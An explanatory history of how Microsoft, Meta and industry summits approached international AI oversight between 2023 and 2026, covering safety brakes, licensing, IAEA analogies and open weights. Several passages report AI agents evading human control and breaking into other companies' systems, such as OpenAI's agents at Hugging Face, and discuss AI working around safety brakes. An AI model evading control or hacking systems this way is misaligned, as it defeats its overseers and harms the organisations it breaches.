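The term "safety brakes" comes from lifts. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of a lift in front of a crowd in New York, and his brake caught the car. Microsoft argued that AI running a power grid, a water system or a city's traffic needs something similar. The requirement would not cover a chatbot that answers a water company's customers. The government would decide which systems count, developers would build in a way to disengage them, and operators would test them regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres,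 whose operators could step in if the first brake failed.

Microsoft acknowledged that a clever enough AI might work around its brakes, but said outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human control. That was true of the models of early 2023, but OpenAI's agents in 2026 were able to evade it. The data-centre operator's brake now looks like the more important one, though it might do little against agents that had already reached other people's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

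Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough for AI applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate when it grants mortgages, whether or not it uses AI to decide. For the most capable models, Microsoft wanted a new US agency to issue licences, endorsing the call Altman had made in the Senate the week before. Developers would tell the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside testers and keep monitoring the model after release. Microsoft suggested defining these models at first by the computing power used to train them, and by their capabilities as soon as possible.

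Data-centre operators would need licences too. Microsoft borrowed a banking rule, "know your customer", which requires banks to check who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. A cloud company would check who was using its most powerful machines, and might have to report any customer using enough computing power to train a large model.

The blueprint contained little about the rest of the world and did not propose a new international body. Microsoft hoped licensing would be a basis for cooperation among countries with "shared safety and security goals". It argued that national rules would not be enough because anyone holding a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can easily move them across a border. It also wanted researchers in allied countries to share a planned American pool of computing power, which it thought would help the work on common rules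 already under way in the G7 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

Five weeks later in Brussels, Smith went further in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, calling for the G7 countries, India and Indonesia to move forward together on shared principles. He wanted a voluntary code built on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Developers would attest that their systems met agreed standards, and approval in one country would count in the others. The countries that signed would then write safety brakes and licensing into their own rules. Smith cited ICAO as a precedent because its common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way.

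Smith added that high-risk systems "could require additional international regulatory agencies", perhaps on ICAO's model. By high-risk he meant systems that run infrastructure or could seriously violate people's rights, so these agencies would have regulated particular uses of AI rather than any sufficiently capable model, as OpenAI's proposed authority would have. If they had followed ICAO's model closely, they would also have had no inspectors in company laboratories. He did not mention the IAEA, although OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, had named it a month earlier.

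### Lessons from five kinds of institution

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed in March 2024 that the search for a single global institution had faded in less than a year. Microsoft had meanwhile been studying the institutions that people kept citing. In October 2023 it hosted experts on these institutions at its campus for a day, and in May 2024 it published their case studies in *Global Governance* (2024), which opens with a chapter of Microsoft's own proposals. The lessons in the case studies are the experts' own, and Microsoft did not adopt all of them.

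David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who practise aviation law, attributed ICAO's success in safety to a division of labour in which governments choose the goals, technical experts work out the standards away from most of the politics, and countries with large markets enforce them. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico was falling short of ICAO's standards and barred its airlines from adding services to the United States, a restriction that lasted until September 2023. ICAO has done less well where countries' interests diverge, for instance on aircraft emissions.

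Christina Parajon Skinner, a law scholar, studied the international bodies that set rules on banking and money laundering. These bodies have no treaty behind them and no legal power, yet most advanced economies follow the banking rules diligently. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the money laundering rules, sends teams to assess each country and publishes the results. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote the comparative chapter, found that when a country lands on the task force's public lists, foreign banks charge its clients more and delay their transactions, which pushes its government to comply. Skinner warned about legitimacy because unelected officials write these rules in meetings that the public can hardly follow, which makes it easier for an industry to capture the bodies.

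Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, both veterans of the IPCC, asked whether the most important knowledge about AI is in open, peer-reviewed literature. If companies hold much of it, a panel that reviews published papers will miss it. They also stressed that the IPCC's influence depends heavily on the UN climate convention, which asks it questions and uses the answers. An AI panel that did not inform a negotiation would have less effect.

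Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director general of CERN, suggested attaching an AI organisation to an existing body so that it could start quickly. A new accelerator takes decades to build, whereas an AI institute could buy computing power fairly fast. He thought companies might join as observers or with associate status, since an organisation with both states and companies as full members would be hard to govern.

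Trevor Findlay, a specialist in nuclear governance, called the IAEA's safeguards "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised". States accepted them in return for nuclear technology. Findlay advised an AI agency to avoid dividing countries permanently into haves and have-nots, and not to wait for every important country to join. The treaty banning nuclear tests, agreed in 1996, is still not in force because every state on a fixed list must ratify it and some refuse. He also thought the IAEA had been wrong to keep industry at a distance, and that an AI body should include companies from the start. But he also notes in his chapter that uranium-mining companies lobbied early on to exempt natural uranium from safeguards, which is a reason for caution about involving industry.

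### A network instead of an inspector

Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, concluded in their foreword that the question was "less about which institutional analogy is most apt" than about which jobs need doing. Microsoft identified four: watching for global dangers, setting standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to AI. It expected many formal and informal institutions to share them, as in finance, and contrasted this with the IAEA, a single organisation that has taken on more jobs over time.

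For the most dangerous models, Microsoft had a fairly detailed plan, which would work like this:

1. The national AI safety institutes would form a network and jointly develop thresholds and tests.
2. A developer planning to train a model above the threshold would notify its home government, and governments in the agreement would tell one another.
3. The cloud company supplying the computing power would check that the developer had given notice. It would also report very large customers to its own home government.
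4. The governments would compare the two sets of reports.
5. Later, developers would have to pass safety tests, and other countries would recognise the result. Cloud companies would need a licence from their home government to serve these developers at all.

The thresholds needed work because the United States and the EU had already set different ones. The United States asked for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵.

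Governments would compare cloud companies' reports of very large customers with developers' notices that they are training powerful models. If a cloud company reports such a customer and no developer has given notice, someone may be training a powerful model in secret. This resembles the IAEA's audits of nuclear plants' records, except that governments would not send inspectors.

This works only if the government and the company are both honest and both inside the agreement. A Chinese developer using a Chinese data centre would appear in neither set of reports unless China joined. Under the plan, developers in countries outside the network "could have the option" of giving notice, but the most worrying ones would presumably not do so. A government could also hide its own military project, since nobody would have the right to inspect it. Microsoft praised the way countries evaluate one another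 under the anti-money-laundering rules, but it did not assign anyone to evaluate the national AI regulators.

Microsoft preferred national oversight because it expected many governments to worry that too much inspection could leak sensitive information, and thought direct supervision by the home government would probably ease that concern. This is a serious argument, because inspectors who can look inside a frontier model could help somebody steal it. Nuclear inspectors have a related problem and manage it with confidentiality rules and restricted access. Microsoft did not discuss whether an AI agency could do the same.

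Microsoft did not endorse an international inspector. It treated the IAEA as evidence that global risks need monitoring, but assigned that monitoring to governments and cloud companies. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* names António Guterres and OpenAI's founders as the leading advocates of a central regulator like the IAEA. Microsoft instead favours connecting the bodies that already exist.

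Four months later, Smith and Crampton (2024) published an updated edition, *Global governance*, after more than a dozen discussions with outside experts. Participants had complained that some policies were moving faster than the science, and had suggested learning from medicines and cybersecurity as well. Smith and Crampton gave the United Nations a larger role in building scientific agreement but still did not propose a central agency. Crampton also served, in a personal capacity, on the UN advisory body whose final report took much the same position that month.

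### 2025: exports

The plan relied on national governments, and its American part soon weakened. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for reports on large training runs. In June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept testing models.

In a post at the start of January 2025, Smith said Microsoft would spend about $80 billion in that financial year on data centres for AI, more than half of it in the United States. He asked the incoming administration to support research, train workers and promote exports of American AI, and warned against heavy-handed regulation that would slow companies down. He had previously supported a new agency with the power to license models and data centres.

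He developed the argument on 8 May, when he testified to the Senate beside Altman. He said the outcome of the race between the United States and China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He drew this lesson from Huawei, the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment was hard to replace once countries had installed it.

Smith mainly criticised a rule, issued in the Biden administration's last week, that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Only 18 close allies were exempt. He wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centres but drop the numerical caps, which he thought would drive countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few days after the hearing.

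The security standards Smith defended are what remained of his 2023 plan, which already required licensed data centres to comply with export controls. The licences were meant to keep dangerous models under control, but by 2025 the standards were mostly a way to reassure Washington that it could let the chips go abroad. Smith and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei wanted to deny rivals the hardware, while Smith wanted everyone else to buy American technology.

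### Nadella and Suleyman

Satya Nadella has spoken about international rules less often than Smith. At Davos in January 2024 he said that a global approach to regulating AI was desirable because the problems were global and needed common norms and standards, but he did not propose an institution. In July 2026 he was among the executives who praised Hassabis's plan for an American standards body, according to The Information.

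Nadella's endorsement is consistent with Microsoft's preference for national bodies and shared tests. It also shows that the company was now prepared to welcome a much weaker body than the government regulator with compulsory licences that Smith had asked for in 2023. Hassabis's body would be mostly industry-funded and would begin with voluntary testing. Microsoft was not among the three companies that later planned the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

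Mustafa Suleyman had been more ambitious about global institutions before he joined Microsoft. In August 2023 he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed three in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*: a scientific panel like the IPCC, a forum where the United States and China would try to avoid an AI arms race, and a board to contain crises, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the banking system. That autumn he and Amodei helped write the proposal for a panel on AI safety. He also told the *Financial Times* that the United States should sell advanced chips only to buyers who promised to follow basic safety standards.

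In the volume published two months after Suleyman joined, Microsoft called for safety rules that are "impermeable", citing an essay by Bremmer and Suleyman. They meant that one country or company outside the rules could undo them for everybody. The network of willing governments that Microsoft favours doesn't meet that standard, because other governments could stay out.

At Microsoft he has talked mostly about how a company should build AI. In November 2025 he announced a team to develop what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would be very capable in particular fields such as medicine but stay under human control. The following month he said Microsoft would stop work on any system that threatened to escape its control. No outsider could check whether Microsoft had kept this promise. In 2023 he had wanted chip sales to depend on such promises. His endorsement of Hassabis's proposal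 in July 2026 suggests that he still sees a need for outside testing, at least by an American body.

### Did Microsoft change less because it asked for less?

Microsoft's positions on international bodies have not contradicted one another. Sam Altman retreated from his proposal for an IAEA-style agency, but Brad Smith had made no such proposal. Microsoft supported a voluntary code in 2023 and a network of institutes in 2024, and in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which is also voluntary. If anything, its international proposals became more demanding between 2023 and 2024, because the network came with compulsory notification and a licence for cloud companies.

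The explanation does not hold for national regulation. In May 2023 Microsoft asked for about as much as Altman did, and in one respect more, because it wanted licences for data centres as well as models. Google, by contrast, opposed a Department of AI. Microsoft therefore did retreat from licensing, and its retreat attracted less attention than Altman's partly because Smith had not become the public face of the idea.

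### A company with many governments as customers

Microsoft's proposals suit its commercial interests. It sells cloud services around the world, and a single approval that counted everywhere would save it the cost of proving the same thing to dozens of regulators. It also took its ideas to each government separately. It published an edition of *Governing AI* for Japan, with the same five points, and another for India. Its report for Britain included both the blueprint and a chapter on its own investment in British AI infrastructure. By the spring of 2024 it had announced more than $17.5 billion of such spending in Australia, Britain, Europe and Japan, as well as a partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

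An international inspectorate would burden Microsoft more than most companies. OpenAI wanted inspectors to track computing power, and in 2023 much of OpenAI's computing power was in a Microsoft complex west of Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft described a machine there with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, built solely for OpenAI. Foreign inspectors tracking the largest training runs would therefore have started with Microsoft.

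Licensing cloud companies could also protect the large ones from competition, since a small data centre would find the security requirements harder to afford. Microsoft anticipated this complaint and said that a licence-holder need not be as large as Microsoft, and that developers should have several suppliers to choose from. The proposal would also burden Microsoft by requiring it to report on its own customers. It acknowledged in 2024 that such reporting raised questions about privacy and governments' sovereignty.

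The sovereignty problem is the harder one for Microsoft, because under its plan a cloud company's home government would control the company's licence. A German developer that rented Microsoft's machines to train a powerful model would depend on a licence from Washington. European governments were already uneasy about relying on American technology in April 2025, when Smith promised in Brussels that Microsoft would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The US order that froze Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 can only have added to that unease. Microsoft may therefore have a commercial reason to want a stronger international body than it proposed, since foreign customers would trust an American licence more if somebody other than the American government could review it.

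## Why has Meta opposed nuclear-style oversight?

Meta seems to be the only one of the five companies that has never asked for a new international body to oversee AI. In 2023 its leaders said the technology was too weak to need one. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that the world would be safer if companies published open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. By 2026 he expected superintelligence within a few years, and Meta was publishing only some of its models. He still opposed outside control, now mainly because it might slow American companies down.

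### LeCun and Clegg

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter than his colleagues. In June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority, he called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That October he told the *Financial Times* that AI had less capacity to learn than a cat. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", he said in the same interview, summarised in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Gizmodo reported that he compared such regulation to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

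LeCun also thought the leading AI companies had a "superiority complex" and trusted only themselves to build AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that at the end of October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Lobbyists call this "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage.

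He made a similar complaint on Twitter to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. The charge of self-interest is weaker against these three because they are academics, and Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

At a conference in Cannes in February 2024, LeCun called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous", arguing that AI makes people smarter while nuclear weapons exist to wipe out cities (Wodecki, 2024, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*). Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, added that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. Both objected to regulating research but not products, and an inspectorate that monitored training runs would regulate research.

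LeCun was giving his own opinions and did not set Meta's policy. That was the job of Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, who was milder. He told the BBC in July 2023 that "the hype has somewhat sort of run ahead of the technology" (Taylor, *Fortune*, 2023). He called the language models of the day "quite stupid" and said they were far from being able to act on their own (Fortune, 2023). He also thought people exaggerated the danger of models that the public could download and modify (The Irish Times, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, 2023). Meta had just released one, Llama 2.

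Clegg's claim contradicted OpenAI's proposal less than it seemed to, because the proposal also exempted the models that existed then. OpenAI's leaders disagreed with Clegg about whether to prepare an institution in advance.

### Zuckerberg's case for open weights, July 2024

Zuckerberg gave the fullest version of Meta's position at the time in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published on 23 July 2024 with a new set of Llama models. He expected open models to win, as the free operating system Linux had, because many developers would improve them. He also admitted a commercial motive. Apple's rules for its phones had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way.

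Zuckerberg argued that open models would cause fewer accidents because outsiders could examine them. As for deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions would stay ahead of criminals because they could run far more copies. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal a file small enough to fit on a portable drive.

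The three men never set out one joint argument against nuclear-style oversight, but put together their points run roughly like this:

1. Today's AI is not dangerous in the way that people who cite the IAEA suppose.
2. Inspectors can guard uranium because it is a physical thing, but anyone can copy software.
3. Licences would protect the companies that already lead.
4. Openness lets more people find and fix faults, and keeps a few companies or governments from controlling AI.

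### How well the arguments hold up

The claim that AI is too weak to worry about has become very hard to defend. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and one of Meta's own models hacked another company. LeCun may still be right that language models learn less efficiently than animals do, but an agent can break into a server without understanding the world as well as an animal does.

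His comparison with jets also supports the case for international oversight. Aviation already existed in 1944, as AI did in 2023, when governments signed the convention that created ICAO. That was eight years before the first jet airliner carried paying passengers, and governments adapted ICAO's standards as jets arrived.

The point about copying is stronger, and several independent experts made it too. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argued that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) pointed out that the IAEA's safeguards cover particular materials and facilities. An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no audit of the stock would reveal the theft.

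Governments also start from a weaker position with AI than they did with nuclear technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

The counterargument is that inspectors could track chips, as OpenAI's leaders suggested, because chips, like uranium, are physical. Zuckerberg accepts that physical goods such as chips can be controlled. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, he wrote that export controls on chips had slowed foreign laboratories and that the United States should keep them. He also expected physical components to be easier to control than "the spread of knowledge", so he wanted governments to restrict the materials for biological and chemical weapons.

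If governments can control chip exports to China, they could presumably count the chips in Meta's data centres. But they can't recover a model once people have copied it, so the ease of copying is a reason to check models before release and a poor argument against checking them at all.

A better objection to counting chips comes from a point Zuckerberg made while writing about something else. He thought a self-improving AI could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. A modest data centre might then produce a dangerous model, and an agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss it.

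LeCun's warning about incumbents was partly right. The companies of the three men he named later planned the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without a government supervisor. But Google had opposed a Department of AI in 2023, and Altman had stopped calling for licences by 2025.

Meta is also an incumbent. It expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land, so a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups and universities would still cover it. Companies just below the threshold have more reason to worry, because they would have to pay for audits as soon as they began to catch up.

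The argument about scrutiny comes from open-source software, where programmers read the code and find flaws, and users install the corrected version. LeCun argued in Cannes that openness likewise lets more people inspect AI's code. In 2026 Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face, which he said had used widely available open models to repair its systems after a security incident. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group usually hostile to Meta, agreed that shared access helps people defend themselves.

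A model's weights are billions of numbers, so nobody can find a flaw by reading them the way a programmer reads code. Researchers can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they cannot make anyone install a repaired version, and a criminal will keep the old one. Some defenses also take longer to develop. A company can patch a server in a day, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best.

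### What an inspector could do about a published model

An inspection regime threatens open release more than it does a closed service. When OpenAI runs a model on computers it controls, it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a safeguard or switch the model off, so an inspector who finds a fault after launch can still demand a fix. When a company publishes a model's weights, people run copies on their own machines, and the company can't see what they do or stop them. They can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, often cheaply.

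A regulator would have to make every decision about an open model before its release, judging both the model as shipped and what a skilled person could turn it into. If the evidence is uncertain, a regulator can allow a closed model's release and monitor it, but it doesn't have that option with an open one. The same test would therefore block more open models than closed ones, even if it was not intended to.

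The IAEA's power to ask for material back has no equivalent either, because nobody can return a file that thousands of people have copied. OpenAI's proposed authority would also have imposed security rules. For a frontier model, these would mean protecting the weights from theft, which a company cannot do if it publishes them. Such rules would in effect ban open release of the most capable models.

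Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk has the same difficulty. He wrote in August 2026 that Meta should be humble about this danger, because history offers little guide to how likely it is, and should change its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". A company could do that with a model it had kept closed, but if it had already published the model, the change would apply only to later ones.

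Open release and inspection could coexist in some form. An agency could exempt small models, as most proposals do, or let a company publish a model's weights some months after launching it as a closed service, once defenders had used it to fix their systems. Either arrangement would slow Meta somewhat.

### From Llama to Muse

Clegg and LeCun both left Meta in 2025. LeCun left to start his own company, so his statements since then do not represent Meta. Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, a Republican who worked in George W. Bush's White House, does not appear to have said publicly whether he would accept an international agency or what he thinks of the 2026 plans for a standards body.

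Zuckerberg grew more cautious about openness in 2025. In a July letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that the company might publish fewer models. Five months earlier, Meta had already said in its *Frontier AI Framework* that it would hold back any model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the danger, and stop developing any model it judged critical-risk.

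In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would "resume" publishing some open models, which implies that it had stopped. The same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and said that developers would get access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta's practice on publishing model weights is now closer to its rivals' than it was in 2024. Its resistance to oversight did not soften as it published less, which suggests that the wish to publish weights was not its main reason for resisting.

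### "Balance of power"

The 2026 essay makes a different argument. Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things and any system has to put some values above others. He concludes that safety comes from many people holding similar power and checking one another. He argues that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He believes the same about hacking. By this reasoning, any rule that restricts who may use AI makes the world more dangerous, because it concentrates power in whoever is exempt.

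This argument is persuasive for the courtroom, because both sides have to turn up and a judge decides. It is less convincing where attack is easier than defence. Giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would help the people developing vaccines, but a single attacker could do enormous harm before the vaccines were ready.

A balance of power also doesn't remove the need for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union balanced each other for decades but still wanted inspections in their 1987 missile treaty, so that each could see what the other had. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". Outsiders can't find out about such models unless someone has the right to inspect the laboratories.

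He admitted that a company that let AI improve itself might end up with more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposed that several companies reach recursive self-improvement at about the same time and devote most of their computing power to serving people. He did not suggest how anyone would check how a rival divided its computing power. An agency that tracked computing power might be able to check this, at least roughly.

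Zuckerberg did propose some oversight, in which frontier companies would give the US government copies of new models during training, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. In one respect he asked more of companies than Hassabis, whose proposed standards body would see a model only in the last weeks before release. But under Zuckerberg's proposal the government could not block anything, and an unfinished model can lack abilities it gains later.

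Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review each release against them. Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide version of this "would be helpful". The directors' independence is limited because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect them.

Zuckerberg did not discuss an international agreement. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by the five companies and found that Meta's dealt only with cooperation between the laboratories and the US government. Meta's statement also did not mention outside audits. Zuckerberg's main objection to delay was that foreign models would "race ahead", and he feared that a policy holding up American releases by even a month could put the American lead at risk. That is a good argument against rules for American companies alone, but an agreement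 that also bound Chinese companies would answer it, if anyone could negotiate and enforce one.

### The standards body and the slowdown

In mid-August 2026, White House officials described their plan for a FINRA-style regulator to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg then raised concerns about it in a phone call with President Trump, according to a Politico report summarised in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

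Accounts of Zuckerberg's call with Trump differ. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reported that Trump placed the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed a national regulator. Another person familiar with the call said that he did not ask Trump to change his mind, only to appoint people who shared the president's views on AI, which generally favour light regulation. 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, gave both versions and reported that Meta declined to comment. In both versions, Zuckerberg wanted a weaker regulator than the one proposed. David Sacks was another critic of the plan, and was by then promoting a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

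Zuckerberg spoke more openly about the proposed slowdown. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for one, he posted that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he wrote. Later that month, he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

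Zuckerberg argued that companies can be trusted to set their own pace because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and because a company whose AI causes harm faces heavy liability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, noted that his position was close to that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had told companies to fix unsafe products and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

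Customers punish an assistant that ignores them. But agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, before any customer had a chance to reject them. Liability covers such cases better, until the damage exceeds what the company can pay. The delay to Muse shows that a company can choose to wait, but not that it would wait if a rival were about to overtake it, which was the case Amodei was worried about.

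The September remarks are also firmer than the August essay, in which Zuckerberg wrote that if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behaviour, the laboratories "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". He has not explained who would call the laboratories together or how they would recognise such signs.

### The international measures Meta has backed

Meta has backed several voluntary international efforts, but none of them would let an outside body inspect its data centres or hold back a model. In December 2023 it helped found the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities from several countries that promotes open AI. At the Bletchley summit it agreed to government testing, and in Seoul it signed the safety commitments. In May 2024 it joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading developers share safety research. In July 2026 it was one of 77 firms, along with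 Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, that signed a letter on open-weight models. It did not sign the Paris Call that November.

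## What did company leaders say at the summits and the United Nations?

Meta backed only voluntary measures, and every commitment that AI companies made at the international summits between 2023 and 2026 was also voluntary. Each company largely judged for itself whether it was meeting its commitments. Some company leaders asked for much more when they spoke individually. Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA, but OpenAI did not sign a commitment to accept such an agency there or at any other meeting.

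| Meeting | What companies agreed to | Binding? | Did a company leader raise an agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, July 2023 | Nothing to sign | – | No. Jack Clark asked governments to learn how to test AI |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Government testing of new models | No | Elon Musk wanted an independent "referee" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No | Not in the commitments |
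| UN Security Council, December 2024 | Nothing to sign | – | No. Yann LeCun argued for open models |
| Paris, February 2025 | No joint safety commitment | – | Demis Hassabis wanted worldwide rules but doubted that countries would agree on them |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing data on how people use AI, and testing in more languages | No | Yes. Altman suggested "something like the IAEA" |
| G7 summit, France, June 2026 | Nothing known | – | Altman proposed an international forum for standards |
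| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Nothing to sign | – | Altman and Dario Amodei asked for shared standards and verification, but not for a new body, according to news reports |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No | Not in the reported terms |

### The Security Council, July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI's leaders had compared AI to nuclear energy. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired it. China's representative said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the US representative warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN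 body modelled on the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC.

Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke for the industry and did not take up the idea of an international AI agency. His published remarks, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), differ by about 20 words from what he said in the chamber. His main point was that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private sector actors". He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of labour that a few companies could make and sell at falling prices. He thought that whoever sells a substitute for human work gains political influence, so governments should build up their own expertise.

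Clark's practical request was for better tests. At the time there were no agreed standards for testing a frontier model, or even best practices, so governments found it hard to hold companies to account, and companies knew far more than the officials dealing with them. He warned that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" that nobody had backed with good measurements. This was a fair warning to anyone who wanted an IAEA for AI straight away, but it left open who should do the testing. His examples were national and regional efforts under way in the EU, China, the United States and Britain, but an international body could have funded the same research.

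Lederer (2023), in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, gave a blunter version of Clark's remarks for the Associated Press than his published text, which mostly says that companies should not be left to do the job alone. In an introduction to that text, Clark added that solving the safety problem might not mean much if a few companies still held the power. An inspectorate like the IAEA would not address that worry, and might add to it by licensing a handful of developers.

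### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Attendees included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman, Nick Clegg and Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI earlier that year. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, which is roughly the climate-style panel Hassabis had asked for a week earlier.

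Companies did not sign the declaration, but on the second day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the leading developers and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. They agreed that governments should help test new frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta took part. The agreement was not legally binding and gave nobody the power to stop a release if a test went badly.

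Britain's new AI Safety Institute had early access to few models in its first months. The following spring, Clegg complained that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His complaint is one of the better arguments for an international body, because a single test that every government recognised would save companies from repeating tests in each country. But Meta opposed such a body, and Clegg wanted the company to deal with its home government instead.

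Testing did improve. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and by the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested a new model from each company before its release. This gave governments access to unreleased models without a treaty, but only because the companies agreed to it.

Musk came closest to asking for an inspector. He told reporters he wanted a "third-party referee" who could watch what the leading companies were doing and raise the alarm. He said he did not know what the rules should be, and argued that insight had to come before oversight. The referee's role resembles the part of the IAEA's job that involves watching and reporting. Musk did not say who would act on the referee's alarm, or whether the referee would be national or international.

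Amodei explained Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had published that September. In it, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and promised to have stronger safeguards ready before its models reached each level. He called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Suleyman, who was still running Inflection AI, told reporters that he did not rule out a pause in development in the next five years.

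### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, 16 companies adopted a version of Amodei's prototype by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the second summit. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly by video. Musk and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined the leaders' session. The signatories included all five companies whose leaders this history covers, as well as companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and one from China, Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

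Each company promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had reduced it.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Not develop or release a model at all if it could not do so.
5. Publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France.

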